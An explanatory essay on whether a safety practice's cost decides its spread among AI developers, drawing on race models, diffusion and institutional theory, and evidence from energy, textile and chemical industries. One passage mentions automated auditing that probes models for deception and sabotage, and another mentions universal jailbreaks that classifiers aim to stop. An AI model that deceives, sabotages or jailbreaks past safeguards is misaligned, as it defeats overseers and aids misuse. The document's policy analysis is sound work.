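# Does cost decide which AI safety practices spread? Costly practices that rivals adopted and cheap ones that many did not

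## The claim that cost decides which safety practices spread

Companies that develop large AI models try to keep them from causing harm by testing for dangerous abilities, filtering requests and answers, and publishing their findings and plans. Many of these practices began as one company's own choice, which its competitors could copy or ignore. A common view in the field is that competitors copy only the cheap ones.

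Two practices do not fit well with the claim that cost decides which safety practices spread. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built to block information about chemical weapons. The filter increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and caused the model to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests, but several rivals later ran filters of their own. The second practice is publishing a whistleblower policy, which tells employees how to report a safety concern and how the company will protect them. This takes little more than a web page, but only Anthropic and OpenAI, of nine large developers, had done it by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade the companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale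 risks.

The cost claim is the hypothesis that the more a safety practice costs a developer, the fewer rivals adopt it. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who has worked on AI safety at both OpenAI and Anthropic, explains the reasoning. An alignment tax, or safety tax, is any extra cost of making a system safe. Suppose several companies start with equally capable models, and one makes its model safer but worse at some task. Customers who care about that task can easily switch to a competitor. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive, and that companies in a highly competitive market could not sustain a significant one unless someone enforced the same standard on all of them. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less than either, though he granted that the products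 differed in other ways. Leike later co-authored the classifier paper, which described a safeguard with more than twice the 10% overhead he had thought might be prohibitive.

If the claim is true, developers will voluntarily adopt few safety practices that are expensive, and the main remedy is to make safeguards cheaper. A good deal of research is already based on that assumption. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) described lowering safety taxes as an active area of work, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) recommended its own training method partly because developers could add it to their existing training with little loss of capability. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, proposed reserving expensive, very safe systems for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk, so that developers would not incur the tax on every task.

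Another way to get more safety is to raise the amount of usefulness a developer will sacrifice for it, which Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* calls the safety budget. A small budget covers routine measures, and a very large one covers not training or releasing a model at all. If cost explains only a little of which practices spread, laws, customers and public scrutiny deserve more of the effort, because they can all enlarge the budget.

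### The developers and their practices

Most of the record concerns nine developers. They differ in whether they publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute recorded what each company had released by June 2026.

| Developer | What it is | Weights released |
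|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US company, maker of Claude | None |
| OpenAI | US company, maker of ChatGPT | Less capable models only (gpt-oss) |
| Google DeepMind | Google's AI laboratory, maker of Gemini | Less capable models only (Gemma) |
| Meta | US owner of Facebook, maker of Muse Spark | Earlier models (Llama), but not Muse Spark |
| xAI | US company, part of SpaceX since February 2026, maker of Grok | An early model only (Grok 1) |
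| Mistral | French company, maker of Mistral Large | Its most capable models |
| DeepSeek | Chinese company, maker of the DeepSeek models | Its most capable models |
| Alibaba | Chinese commerce and cloud group, maker of Qwen | Less capable Qwen models only |
| Z.ai | Chinese company, maker of GLM | Its most capable models |

Some of these practices are documents. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published one. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a new model and describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives its model before a user's first message, and some developers publish theirs. A behaviour specification describes in detail how a developer intends its models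 to behave. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, is about 28,000 words long.

Other practices are technical, such as using classifiers, which are models, separate or built in, that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. In Sharma and colleagues' design, one classifier checks the request. Another scores the answer as the main model writes it, and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. The design is mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are reusable ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. Someone without training who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works nearly every time is more dangerous than one that works once. Classifiers and controls on user accounts are the main parts of heightened misuse safeguards, the extra protection developers put around models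 that might help someone make weapons or mount serious cyberattacks.

### What counts as adoption

A safety practice here means something a developer keeps doing or keeps in force to lower the risk from its models, and that another developer could copy. A standing rule about when to cancel launches is a practice, but a decision to cancel one launch is not. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes adoption, a single firm's decision to use a technology, from diffusion, the wider process by which use grows. The claim that cost decides which practices spread is about diffusion, but the evidence for it consists of individual adoptions.

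Adoption comes in degrees. A developer has adopted a practice in name if it says it has the practice or has some version of it, and in effect if its version works about as well as the best developers' versions. Seven of the nine developers promised to publish a safety framework when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Two years later, Mistral and Z.ai, which both signed, had not done so. xAI had, but the experts who graded its framework for the Future of Life Institute found no defined decision-maker in it and judged its thresholds to be in effect non-binding. A count of adopters could therefore come to seven, five or fewer, depending on whether it requires a promise, a published framework or an effective one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but that evidence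 of how well these work over the long term is limited.

The distinction between adopting a practice in name and in effect matters to the cost claim, because a developer can often reduce a practice's cost by doing it less well. The prototype filter that Anthropic first exposed to outside attackers was very hard to break, but it refused far more requests than later versions. Loosening a filter's threshold annoys fewer customers but also stops fewer attacks. So even if every developer has a filter, cost might still decide which developers have a good one.

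It also matters which developers were eligible to adopt a practice, meaning that it was possible and relevant for them. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai can filter requests on their own services, but they cannot impose a filter on people who download the weights and run the model elsewhere. A developer whose models cannot help anyone build a weapon has little to filter. Membership can also affect eligibility. The three Chinese companies did not report under the G7's voluntary transparency scheme, but China is not in the G7. It would be a mistake to count such companies as having declined a practice because of its cost, and with only nine developers, two or three wrong entries change the result.

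### What a practice costs

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. A developer that runs a classifier alongside its main model, for example, pays for the extra computing on every request. Leike suggested measuring lost performance in computing too, by asking how much more the safer model needs to match the quality of the less safe one. If the safer model must always produce two answers and pick the better one, it needs 100% more computing.

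The cost of delay is harder to estimate. OpenAI needed about nine months to turn GPT-3, an early language model, into a version that followed instructions. Leike estimated that it could later do the same work in about three months, using the tools and data it had built. How much a lost month matters depends on how much a developer gains by being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that developers lose most by being careful when that gain is large. They also acknowledged that the gain may be small or absent, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about regulation.

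A filter also blocks some legitimate questions. In Anthropic's test, this happened to 0.38% of requests, or about one in 260. It probably affects chemists and biologists more than people who want help with a letter.

A safety practice can cost a developer far more in lost sales than in computing and engineering. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result. Such limits need almost no computing and little engineering.

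Safety practices take staff time to collect data, run tests, write documents and answer outsiders' questions. Leike roughly guessed that making GPT-3 follow instructions cost OpenAI 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. He added that most of that expense would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, which implies that such work is a greater burden for a small developer than for a large one.

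Finally, disclosure can harm the company. A published document can help competitors, people trying to get around a safeguard, and plaintiffs. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and cited the Model Spec in an amended complaint as evidence that the company had deliberately removed safety protections. Whatever the courts decide, a company lawyer could conclude that it is safer not to have a behaviour specification that plaintiffs can quote.

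The same practice is often cheap in one of these ways and costly in another. The whistleblower policy needs no computing and delays nothing, but it exposes the company's internal rules to regulators, journalists and prospective staff, and employees can later hold the company to it. A developer that has already written a behaviour specification for its own training can publish it at almost no extra cost, while a developer without one must first settle thousands of words of policy. Training a model to follow instructions took OpenAI months and a large team, but it also made a better product. Leike reported that people on average preferred a small model trained this way to a model without this training that was more than a hundred times larger. Unless a claim about cost specifies the kind of cost and the developer who bears it, a practice can be labelled cheap or costly afterwards to match whether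 it spread.

### What a counterexample can show

In its strong form, the cost claim is that costly practices never spread, and a single costly practice that several rivals adopted is enough to refute it. The weak form is only that costly practices spread less often than cheap ones, so no single case can refute it. Suppose 5 of 20 costly practices spread, and 12 of 20 cheap ones did. A critic could list 13 counterexamples (the 5 costly practices that spread and the 8 cheap ones that did not), but the weak claim would still be true, because the rates are 25% and 60%. Testing it requires both rates, which means also counting the costly practices that did not spread and the cheap ones that did.

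Neither form of the claim settles the policy question of whether making a given practice cheaper would spread it further. That depends on what else varies with cost. A developer may accept a high cost because the practice brings it private benefits, such as avoiding incidents, fines or the loss of customers. Askell and colleagues list several such benefits and point out that firms will underinvest in preventing harms to people who are not their customers. If the most costly practices also bring the largest private benefits, cost could matter a great deal and still show no relation to adoption. The claim could be restated in terms of net cost, with the benefits subtracted, but it would then mean little more than that companies do what they find worthwhile, and any record of adoption would confirm it.

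The record has other weaknesses. People remember surprising cases, and the filter and the whistleblower policy make a good pair because they are surprising. A ready-made list of practices is more reliable than memory, but lists are biased too. The Future of Life Institute chose its 37 indicators partly because they show differences between companies, which tends to leave out practices that all or none of the companies follow. It also had to leave out anything companies keep private. For instance, outsiders can rarely see how much companies spend on protecting model weights from theft, which may be among the largest safety costs.

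The nine developers also watch one another, so their choices are not nine independent observations. When five companies share a practice, one may have adopted it independently and the other four in response. Some developers have written this attention to competitors into their rules. Anthropic's framework once committed the company to pause on its own if risks grew too high, but now makes any pause depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

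Cost can also change after adoption, partly because of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overhead and refusals of Anthropic's earlier filter had limited its use. The new version needed less than a fortieth of the computing of a more robust but heavier filter developed along the way, and it flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Judged by their cost in 2026, classifiers would count as a cheap practice that spread, although the first companies to run them had decided at the old cost. Testing the cost claim therefore requires knowing what each rival expected to pay when it made its choice, which companies seldom publish.

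## What economic and sociological theory predicts

The price of a safety practice is only part of what a developer has to think about before copying it. It also matters what the developer gains, and how much business it loses to rivals that do without. A simple adoption rule combines these. The developer adopts when

b ≥ c + L(1 − k/n)

Here b is the developer's private benefit from the practice, and c is its direct cost, such as computing and staff time. L is the competitive loss a developer would suffer if it alone had the practice, and k is the number of its n rivals that already have it. The competitive loss shrinks as more rivals adopt the practice and reaches zero when all of them have.

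Suppose there are five similar developers and a practice with b = 13, c = 6 and L = 8. Adopting first would cost 6 + 8 = 14 for a benefit of 13, so no developer does it. Once one developer has the practice, only three of the next adopter's four rivals lack it, so its total cost is 6 + 8 × ¾ = 12 and it adopts. The remaining three adopt at costs of 10, 8 and 6. The same practice, at the same direct cost, can therefore end up with no adopters or five, depending on whether any developer adopts first. The first adopter might be a company whose founders worry more than others about misuse, or one with a large customer that insists on the practice.

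Expectations can also start the process. If a developer thinks each rival will adopt with probability p, it can use p in place of k/n. With these numbers, it gains by adopting if p is above one in eight.

A practice that costs almost nothing, with c = 0.1, never spreads if it brings the developer only b = 0.05. Even if every rival had adopted it and there were no competitive loss, the developer would be slightly worse off for adopting it. Society might gain a great deal, but the rule does not include that gain. In a real company, managers might not even consider a practice with so little at stake for the company.

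Cost alone predicts which practices developers adopt only if private benefit does not rise with cost. If every practice brought a benefit of 5 and adopters lost nothing to competitors, developers would adopt every practice that cost up to 5 and none that cost more. But suppose the benefit is always one and a half times the cost, and the first adopter loses 2 to competitors. A practice that costs 2 then brings a benefit of 3, which is less than the 4 the first adopter would lose in total, so nobody starts. A practice that costs 6 brings a benefit of 9, which is more than the total loss of 8, so it spreads. Developers then adopt the expensive practices and skip the cheap ones. Something similar could happen in AI if developers spend most on preventing the accidents that would hurt them most.

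### Racing to the bottom

The pessimistic theories focus on L. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

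Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n when there are n teams. Teams stop cutting safety where the gain and the loss balance, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 1/2, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams settle on 1/5, which gives an 80% chance. If the two teams halve their enmity, they have no reason to cut safety.

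More surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know both their own capability and their rivals'. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that knows a competitor is close behind has more reason to cut corners. System cards could therefore add to the danger, since competitors can learn from them how capable a new model is.

How soon the race will end also matters. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers that tend to copy more successful strategies. Some always take precautions, some never do, and others take them in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move. Developers that skip precautions work faster, by a factor s, but risk a disaster. When the final prize is close, everyone is better off with precautions if the risk of disaster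 exceeds 1 − 1/s, but precautions win out only if it exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, competition leaves everybody worse off. At a risk of 75%, for example, an average of 81% of developers never took precautions.

With the same risk but a very distant prize, that share was only 13% to 20%. The gains from each round then matter more than the prize, and developers that match their opponents lose little by starting carefully. Anthropic's framework has long allowed for this sort of matching. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of the company's staff, points out that the framework always stated that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

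Both models treat safety mainly as a loss of speed, which limits what they can predict about particular practices. They fit a long period of testing before release quite well, but they fit a filter less well, because a filter makes a finished model more expensive to run and delays the next one only if it takes computing away from training. A whistleblower policy delays nothing, so a race gives developers no reason to skip it.

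Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. AI customers can seldom judge how safe a complex model is, so they find it harder to apply this pressure, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for safety that customers cannot detect.

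The same paper describes the choice as a game in which each of two companies either develops AI responsibly or does not. Five factors make responsible development more likely, and they correspond roughly to the terms of the adoption rule. The first is each company's trust that the other will be responsible, which is the expected value of k/n. Two factors raise b, which is higher when the companies gain more if both are responsible and when both lose more if neither is. The last two reduce L, which is lower when a responsible company loses less if the other is irresponsible and when a company gains less by being irresponsible.

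OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of this work, gives an example of a small L from electronics. Manufacturers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union. A manufacturer that kept using it could not enter that market, so it did not threaten the others there.

Askell and colleagues also expected companies to cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, as AI developers do, because each can respond to what the others did last time. Two developers could most directly escape the deadlock in the worked example by agreeing to adopt the practice together. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that the possibility of antitrust action may deter competitors from working together on safety, even if their legal worries are unfounded.

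### Racing to the top

Competition might also give companies incentives to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "race to the top" in announcing the third version of its safety framework. A leading developer that adopts a safeguard and still sells its models adds one to k. It may also raise b for its rivals, because customers, officials and job applicants begin to ask why the other companies have nothing similar.

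Anthropic offers its own framework as evidence. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first version in 2023, and that it could implement the stronger safeguards it activated in May 2025 at reasonable cost. But Anthropic is judging its own strategy, and the order of events does not prove that its framework caused the others. Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that regulatory pressure on all three companies could also explain the similarity.

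Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models gave developers strong incentives to build better tools for finding and fixing misbehaviour. This argument does not depend on a leader. One such tool is Petri, an automated auditor that tests a model in realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage and other faults. Rinehart reports that misbehaviour on Petri's tests fell substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but describes xAI as "a different story altogether". The argument is most convincing for faults that annoy customers, since fixing them also improves the product. It is weaker for safeguards against weapons, because most of the people they protect are not the developer's customers.

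xAI also illustrates the main objection to relying on a race to the top, which is that pressure to be safer does not bring in every developer. Return to the practice with c = 6 and L = 8, but suppose that the fifth developer's private benefit is only 5. It stays out even when all four rivals have adopted, because the direct cost alone exceeds what it gains. The other four keep the practice, since one holdout costs each of them only 2. But a person who wants help with a weapon can simply go to the fifth. Slow adoption is a problem too: Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's first one.

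Rivals can also follow a leader that weakens its safety practices. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, predicts that Anthropic's changes to its framework will affect what other companies do, and raises the concern that they will use the changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A leader can also demonstrate only the practices it can carry out alone. Anthropic thinks the strictest safeguards in its earlier framework might be impossible without collective action. Its example is protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers. The research institute RAND judged that this is not currently possible and will likely require help from national security agencies.

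### How new practices spread

The economic models take the private benefit as given, but a company first has to believe that there is one. Sociologists have studied this question for decades. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, a survey of research on how new ideas and products spread, lists five attributes that help an innovation along:

- relative advantage, or how much better it seems than what people already have
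- compatibility with their values, experience and needs
- low complexity, so that it is easy to understand and use
- trialability, the chance to try it on a small scale first
- observability, or how easily others can see its results

In the studies Rogers collected, the five attributes together accounted for 49% to 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. Adoption depends on how potential adopters see an innovation, which may differ from how experts would rate it.

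Relative advantage includes low initial cost, but also profit, saved effort, quick reward and status. Status can lead people to buy something because it is impressive. Rogers's example is the Harvestore, a tall blue silo of steel and glass that cost American farmers between $30,000 and $70,000. Most agricultural experts recommended something cheaper, but a Harvestore was easy to see from the road. A well-known safeguard could bring an AI developer similar prestige with customers and recruits.

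Rogers also gives a reason why nearly free practices can fail to spread. Preventive innovations, such as seat belts, inoculations and insurance, spread especially slowly. People adopt them to avoid an unwanted future event, so the reward comes at an unknown time, if at all, and people can't see the accidents they prevented. Most AI safety practices are preventive, so on this theory most of them should spread slowly. A filter has some advantages over a whistleblower policy, because a company can try it on a fraction of its traffic, adjust the threshold and count what it blocks each day, while the policy may go unused for years.

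This research may not apply well to AI. Most of the people studied were American commercial farmers, whereas AI developers are organisations, which Rogers expected to adopt innovations more slowly than individuals because more people have a say. Researchers also usually measured the attributes after people had adopted or rejected the innovation. Someone who has bought a silo will probably speak well of it, so the attributes may predict future adoption less well than they explain past adoption.

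### Why organisations become alike

A company may also adopt a practice because companies of its kind are supposed to have it. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, identified three ways organisations in the same field become similar. Political influence and the need to appear legitimate coerce them into conforming. They imitate other organisations when they are uncertain what to do. Professional norms spread as an occupation develops shared standards and its members move between employers.

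Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of their cases, the New York public television station WNET. The station depended on government money during the Reagan-era budget cuts, so it was under pressure not to upset its critics in Washington. Its consultants, who carried a few standard models from client to client, also suggested replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and WNET came to look like any other broadcaster.

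AI safety practices can spread by all three routes, none of which requires a practice to be cheap. Governments can demand a practice or make clear that they expect it. Developers are unsure which safeguards work best, so it is reasonable for them to copy a respected competitor. Researchers such as Leike take their ideas of proper practice with them when they change companies.

Cost may still affect how seriously a company carries the practice out. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* explains that organisations conform to "rationalized myths", widespread beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like. A company can often satisfy such a belief by having the right document or department without changing its daily work, which sociologists call decoupling. The theory predicts that many developers will adopt an expected practice in name, but fewer will carry it out if that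 is expensive.

In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, Beckert (2010) objects that this line of research has concentrated on growing similarity and overlooked cases where institutions grow apart. AI developers could plausibly grow apart too. Companies that sell to banks and hospitals might come to share one idea of what a responsible developer does, while companies that release their model weights might come to share a different one.

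### Self-regulation to forestall a law

Industries sometimes set rules for themselves in the hope that lawmakers will then leave them alone. For a developer with this motive, b includes its share of the costs of the law it hopes to avoid, which can justify an expensive practice if the law would be more expensive.

When a voluntary standard helps prevent a law, every company benefits, including those that did not adopt the standard. Suppose a law would cost each of five developers 20, and a voluntary standard would reduce the chance of it from 50% to 20% if all five joined. Each developer's expected cost from the law would fall by 6. But if each member contributes equally to that reduction, one developer's joining lowers the chance by only 6 percentage points, which saves it an expected 1.2. If joining costs each developer 2, all five are better off if they all join than if none do, but each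 does best by staying out while the other four join.

An industry therefore needs a way to deal with members that do not do their share. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an inspection body that American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose meaningful sanctions.

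This theory also predicts that developers will adopt more practices when a law looks likely, lose interest when the threat recedes, and prefer practices that lawmakers can see. However, some companies may want the law. A developer that plans to use a safeguard anyway benefits if its rivals must use it too, because k/n becomes 1 and the competitive loss disappears. Microsoft, for example, called for regulation that would make companies invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition.

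### Where the predictions differ

Most of these theories make different predictions once practices are sorted by cost and visibility. A practice is visible if customers, officials or rivals can easily see that a developer has it and what it does. A misuse filter is costly and visible, since users see its refusals and outsiders can try to break it. Protecting model weights against theft is costly and largely hidden. Publishing a system prompt is cheap and visible, while an internal rule about who hears employees' safety concerns is cheap and hidden. A published whistleblower policy is only partly visible, because anyone can read it but few people outside the company can see whether it works.

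The cost claim differs most from its competitors over costly practices that outsiders can see and cheap ones that they cannot.

| Theory | Costly and visible | Costly and hidden | Cheap and visible | Cheap and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost claim | Few adopt | Few adopt | Most adopt | Most adopt |
| Race to the bottom | Few adopt if it slows development | Developers cut it first | No pressure against it | No pressure against it |
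| Race to the top | Spreads once a leader shows it is workable, with some holdouts | Few adopt | Spreads quickly | Few adopt |
| Rogers's five attributes | Spreads if status or other gains outweigh the cost | Spreads very slowly | Spreads fastest | Spreads slowly, especially if it only prevents a distant harm |
| Pressure to conform | Many adopt in name, fewer in effect | Spreads mainly through law or staff who change employers | Nearly all adopt | Spreads where the profession expects it |
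| Self-regulation to forestall a law | Spreads while a costlier law looks likely | Few adopt | Spreads first when a law looks likely | Few adopt |

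## Cost and the adoption of safety practices in other industries

Nine AI developers are too few to test these theories properly, but older industries have hundreds or thousands of firms. In these larger samples, firms adopt costly practices less often than cheap ones, but the effect is modest. Many firms turn down practices that would cost very little or even make them money.

### How well cost predicts adoption

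Tornatzky and Klein (1982) reviewed 75 articles on how an innovation's characteristics relate to its adoption, and meta-analysed their results. Compatibility, relative advantage and complexity, all on Rogers's list, had the most consistent significant relationships with adoption. According to Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams (2014), who updated the work in *Innovation Adoption Attributes*, the 1982 review found no statistically significant relationship between cost and adoption.

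Cost may still matter, since the pooled studies covered very different innovations. Kapoor and colleagues found a significant relationship between cost and adoption in research published between 1996 and 2011, but only 7 of the 29 studies that considered cost reported statistics on it. Two studies they discuss found that higher costs discouraged adoption, one found no effect, and two found that the cost of switching had a positive effect.

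Even the better predictors are fairly weak on their own. Weigel, Hazen and colleagues (2014), in *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems*, pooled 58 articles on computer systems and software. Adoption correlated with compatibility at 0.43, relative advantage at 0.42 and complexity at −0.28. Squaring these figures shows that compatibility and relative advantage could each account for about 18% of the variation in adoption on their own, and complexity for about 8%. They did not test cost separately, but cost is part of relative advantage, so these results fit the adoption rule, which weighs cost against benefit.

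*Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) offers a better test because it has both a price for each practice and an estimate of what it would save. It uses records from a US government programme that sends engineering students and faculty to small and medium-sized factories, free of charge, to look for ways to save energy. The sample covers 38,920 projects recommended to 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000. On average, a project would cost $7,400, save about $5,600 a year and recover its cost in 1.29 years. Plants adopted only 53% of the projects. By the teams' estimates, the rejected projects would have cost $186 million in total and saved $117 million a year, so they would have paid for themselves in about 19 months.

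| Type of project | Number recommended | Average cost | Average payback (years) | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (maintenance, scheduling) | 1,471 | $2,600 | 0.93 | 50% |
| Combustion (ovens, boilers) | 2,358 | $5,100 | 0.99 | 56% |
| Motors and other equipment | 13,783 | $5,300 | 1.22 | 60% |
| Buildings (lighting, ventilation) | 14,208 | $6,200 | 1.47 | 51% |
| Heating and cooling | 6,790 | $9,000 | 1.23 | 44% |
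| Industrial design | 145 | $34,000 | 1.44 | 38% |
| Electrical power | 155 | $287,100 | 1.82 | 30% |

The most expensive types had the lowest adoption rates. Since the types differ in other ways too, Anderson and Newell also compared projects recommended to the same plant, so that the result would not reflect some plants being keener on new equipment in general. A 10% higher cost lowered the chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, and 10% higher annual savings raised it by about 0.6. At that rate, a typical project's chance of adoption falls by about 6 points if its cost doubles and by about 20 if its cost rises tenfold.

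Plants adopted about 70% of the projects with a payback period close to zero and about 30% of those with a nine-year payback. This is good evidence for the weak form of the cost claim, but it contradicts the strong form.

Plants reacted about 40% more strongly to the upfront cost than to the yearly savings, whereas a firm that weighed one against the other would react equally to both. The upfront cost may therefore influence decisions beyond its effect on net benefit. One reason could be that the cost is certain and the savings are not. Another could be that larger sums need approval from more people. Projects of $10,000 or more often had to compete for the plant's capital budget, while smaller ones could be paid for from production or maintenance budgets. An AI safeguard that needs a share of the company's computing might also require approval from more people.

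### Why firms turn down cheap practices

Operations projects cost the least and paid back fastest, yet plants adopted only half of them. Anderson and Newell suggest that these projects had costs the visiting teams did not record, such as temporarily stopping production. Plants gave reasons for rejecting 12,147 projects between 1991 and 2000. The most common reason, given for 27% of them, was that the plant was still considering the project. Plants rejected about 7% because the initial expense was too high, another 7% because they lacked the staff, and 2% because of bureaucratic restrictions. The answers don't show whether cost decided the refusals, because most of the reasons could be either economic or institutional. Anderson and Newell could classify up to 93% of the refusals as economic and up to 82% as institutional.

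Some refusals to carry out energy-saving projects may have been sensible, even if they look foolish. In earlier studies of energy programmes run by utilities, projects typically achieved only 50% to 80% of the predicted savings.

An experiment can avoid this problem by measuring what firms actually gain. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, offered free consulting on management to randomly chosen Indian textile plants and compared them with control plants. The study ran from 2008 to 2011 and covered 17 firms, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. The consultants first examined how each firm was managed and then spent four months helping it to improve, as Bloom (2011) explains in a policy brief also called *Does management matter?*

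Productivity in the plants that received the help rose by 17% in the first year. Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises trials of this kind, reports that quality defects fell by about a third and annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consulting cost the researchers $75,000 per plant, half the consultants' normal price.

The firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they were unaware of them or doubted their value. Many did not measure defects, machine downtime or stock, apparently because they doubted that doing so would raise profits, although such measurement was already common elsewhere. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that firms were often unaware of rarer practices, such as daily factory meetings, but calls this evidence speculative. Firms that received only a diagnosis typically did not adopt the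 more complex practices. Competition did not drive the badly managed firms out of business, and Bloom and colleagues think this is because limits on managers' time kept the better firms from expanding enough.

The benefits of many safety practices are much harder to see than a fall in a factory's defect count. A well-known comparison is between anaesthesia and antisepsis in nineteenth-century surgery. The dentist William Morton publicly demonstrated ether as an anaesthetic in Boston in October 1846, and surgeons in London and Paris were using it before the end of the year. Joseph Lister published his method of preventing infection with carbolic acid in 1867, but many surgeons were still not following it properly more than a decade later.

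Neither chemical was expensive. The surgeon Atul Gawande argued in the *New Yorker* in 2013 that anaesthesia dealt with a problem everyone could see at once, and made the surgeon's work easier because the patient no longer struggled. The benefit of antisepsis, which dealt with invisible germs, came days later, and in the meantime the acid irritated the surgeon's hands.

Lister reported 16 deaths in 35 amputations before he introduced antisepsis and 6 deaths in 40 afterwards. That is a large improvement, but a surgeon who performed five amputations a year would have seen deaths fall from about two a year to about one, and could easily have attributed the difference to luck.

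A defender of the cost claim could reply that antisepsis took more effort than anaesthesia, if not more money. It required more care at every stage of an operation, and it made little sense to surgeons who did not believe in germs. But anaesthesia also took skill, and it could kill the patient. Nobody can say how much of the gap in adoption came from visibility by comparing only two innovations that differ in so many ways.

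### Joining without improving

In the chemical industry, researchers could check whether companies that signed up to a safety programme also put it into practice. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, started the programme, called Responsible Care, in October 1989. Over the previous decade, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people.

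Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste, for instance, but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify it. The association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that Michael Lenox, who studied the programme with Andrew King, doubted that it could work well with few costs and no means of enforcement.

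*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox took the emissions that facilities must report to the US government, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business.

Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities. Companies were more likely to belong if they were large, well known, focused on chemicals or more polluting than similar companies. Such companies had more to gain from a better reputation or from the protection that membership offered. Private benefit therefore seems to explain who joined, though King and Lenox did not measure what joining cost each company.

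Members did not improve faster than other companies, and in the simpler statistical models they improved significantly more slowly. That difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the results don't show that the programme made its members worse. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But after 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. One possible explanation is that the programme drew the attention of campaigners and officials to companies outside it.

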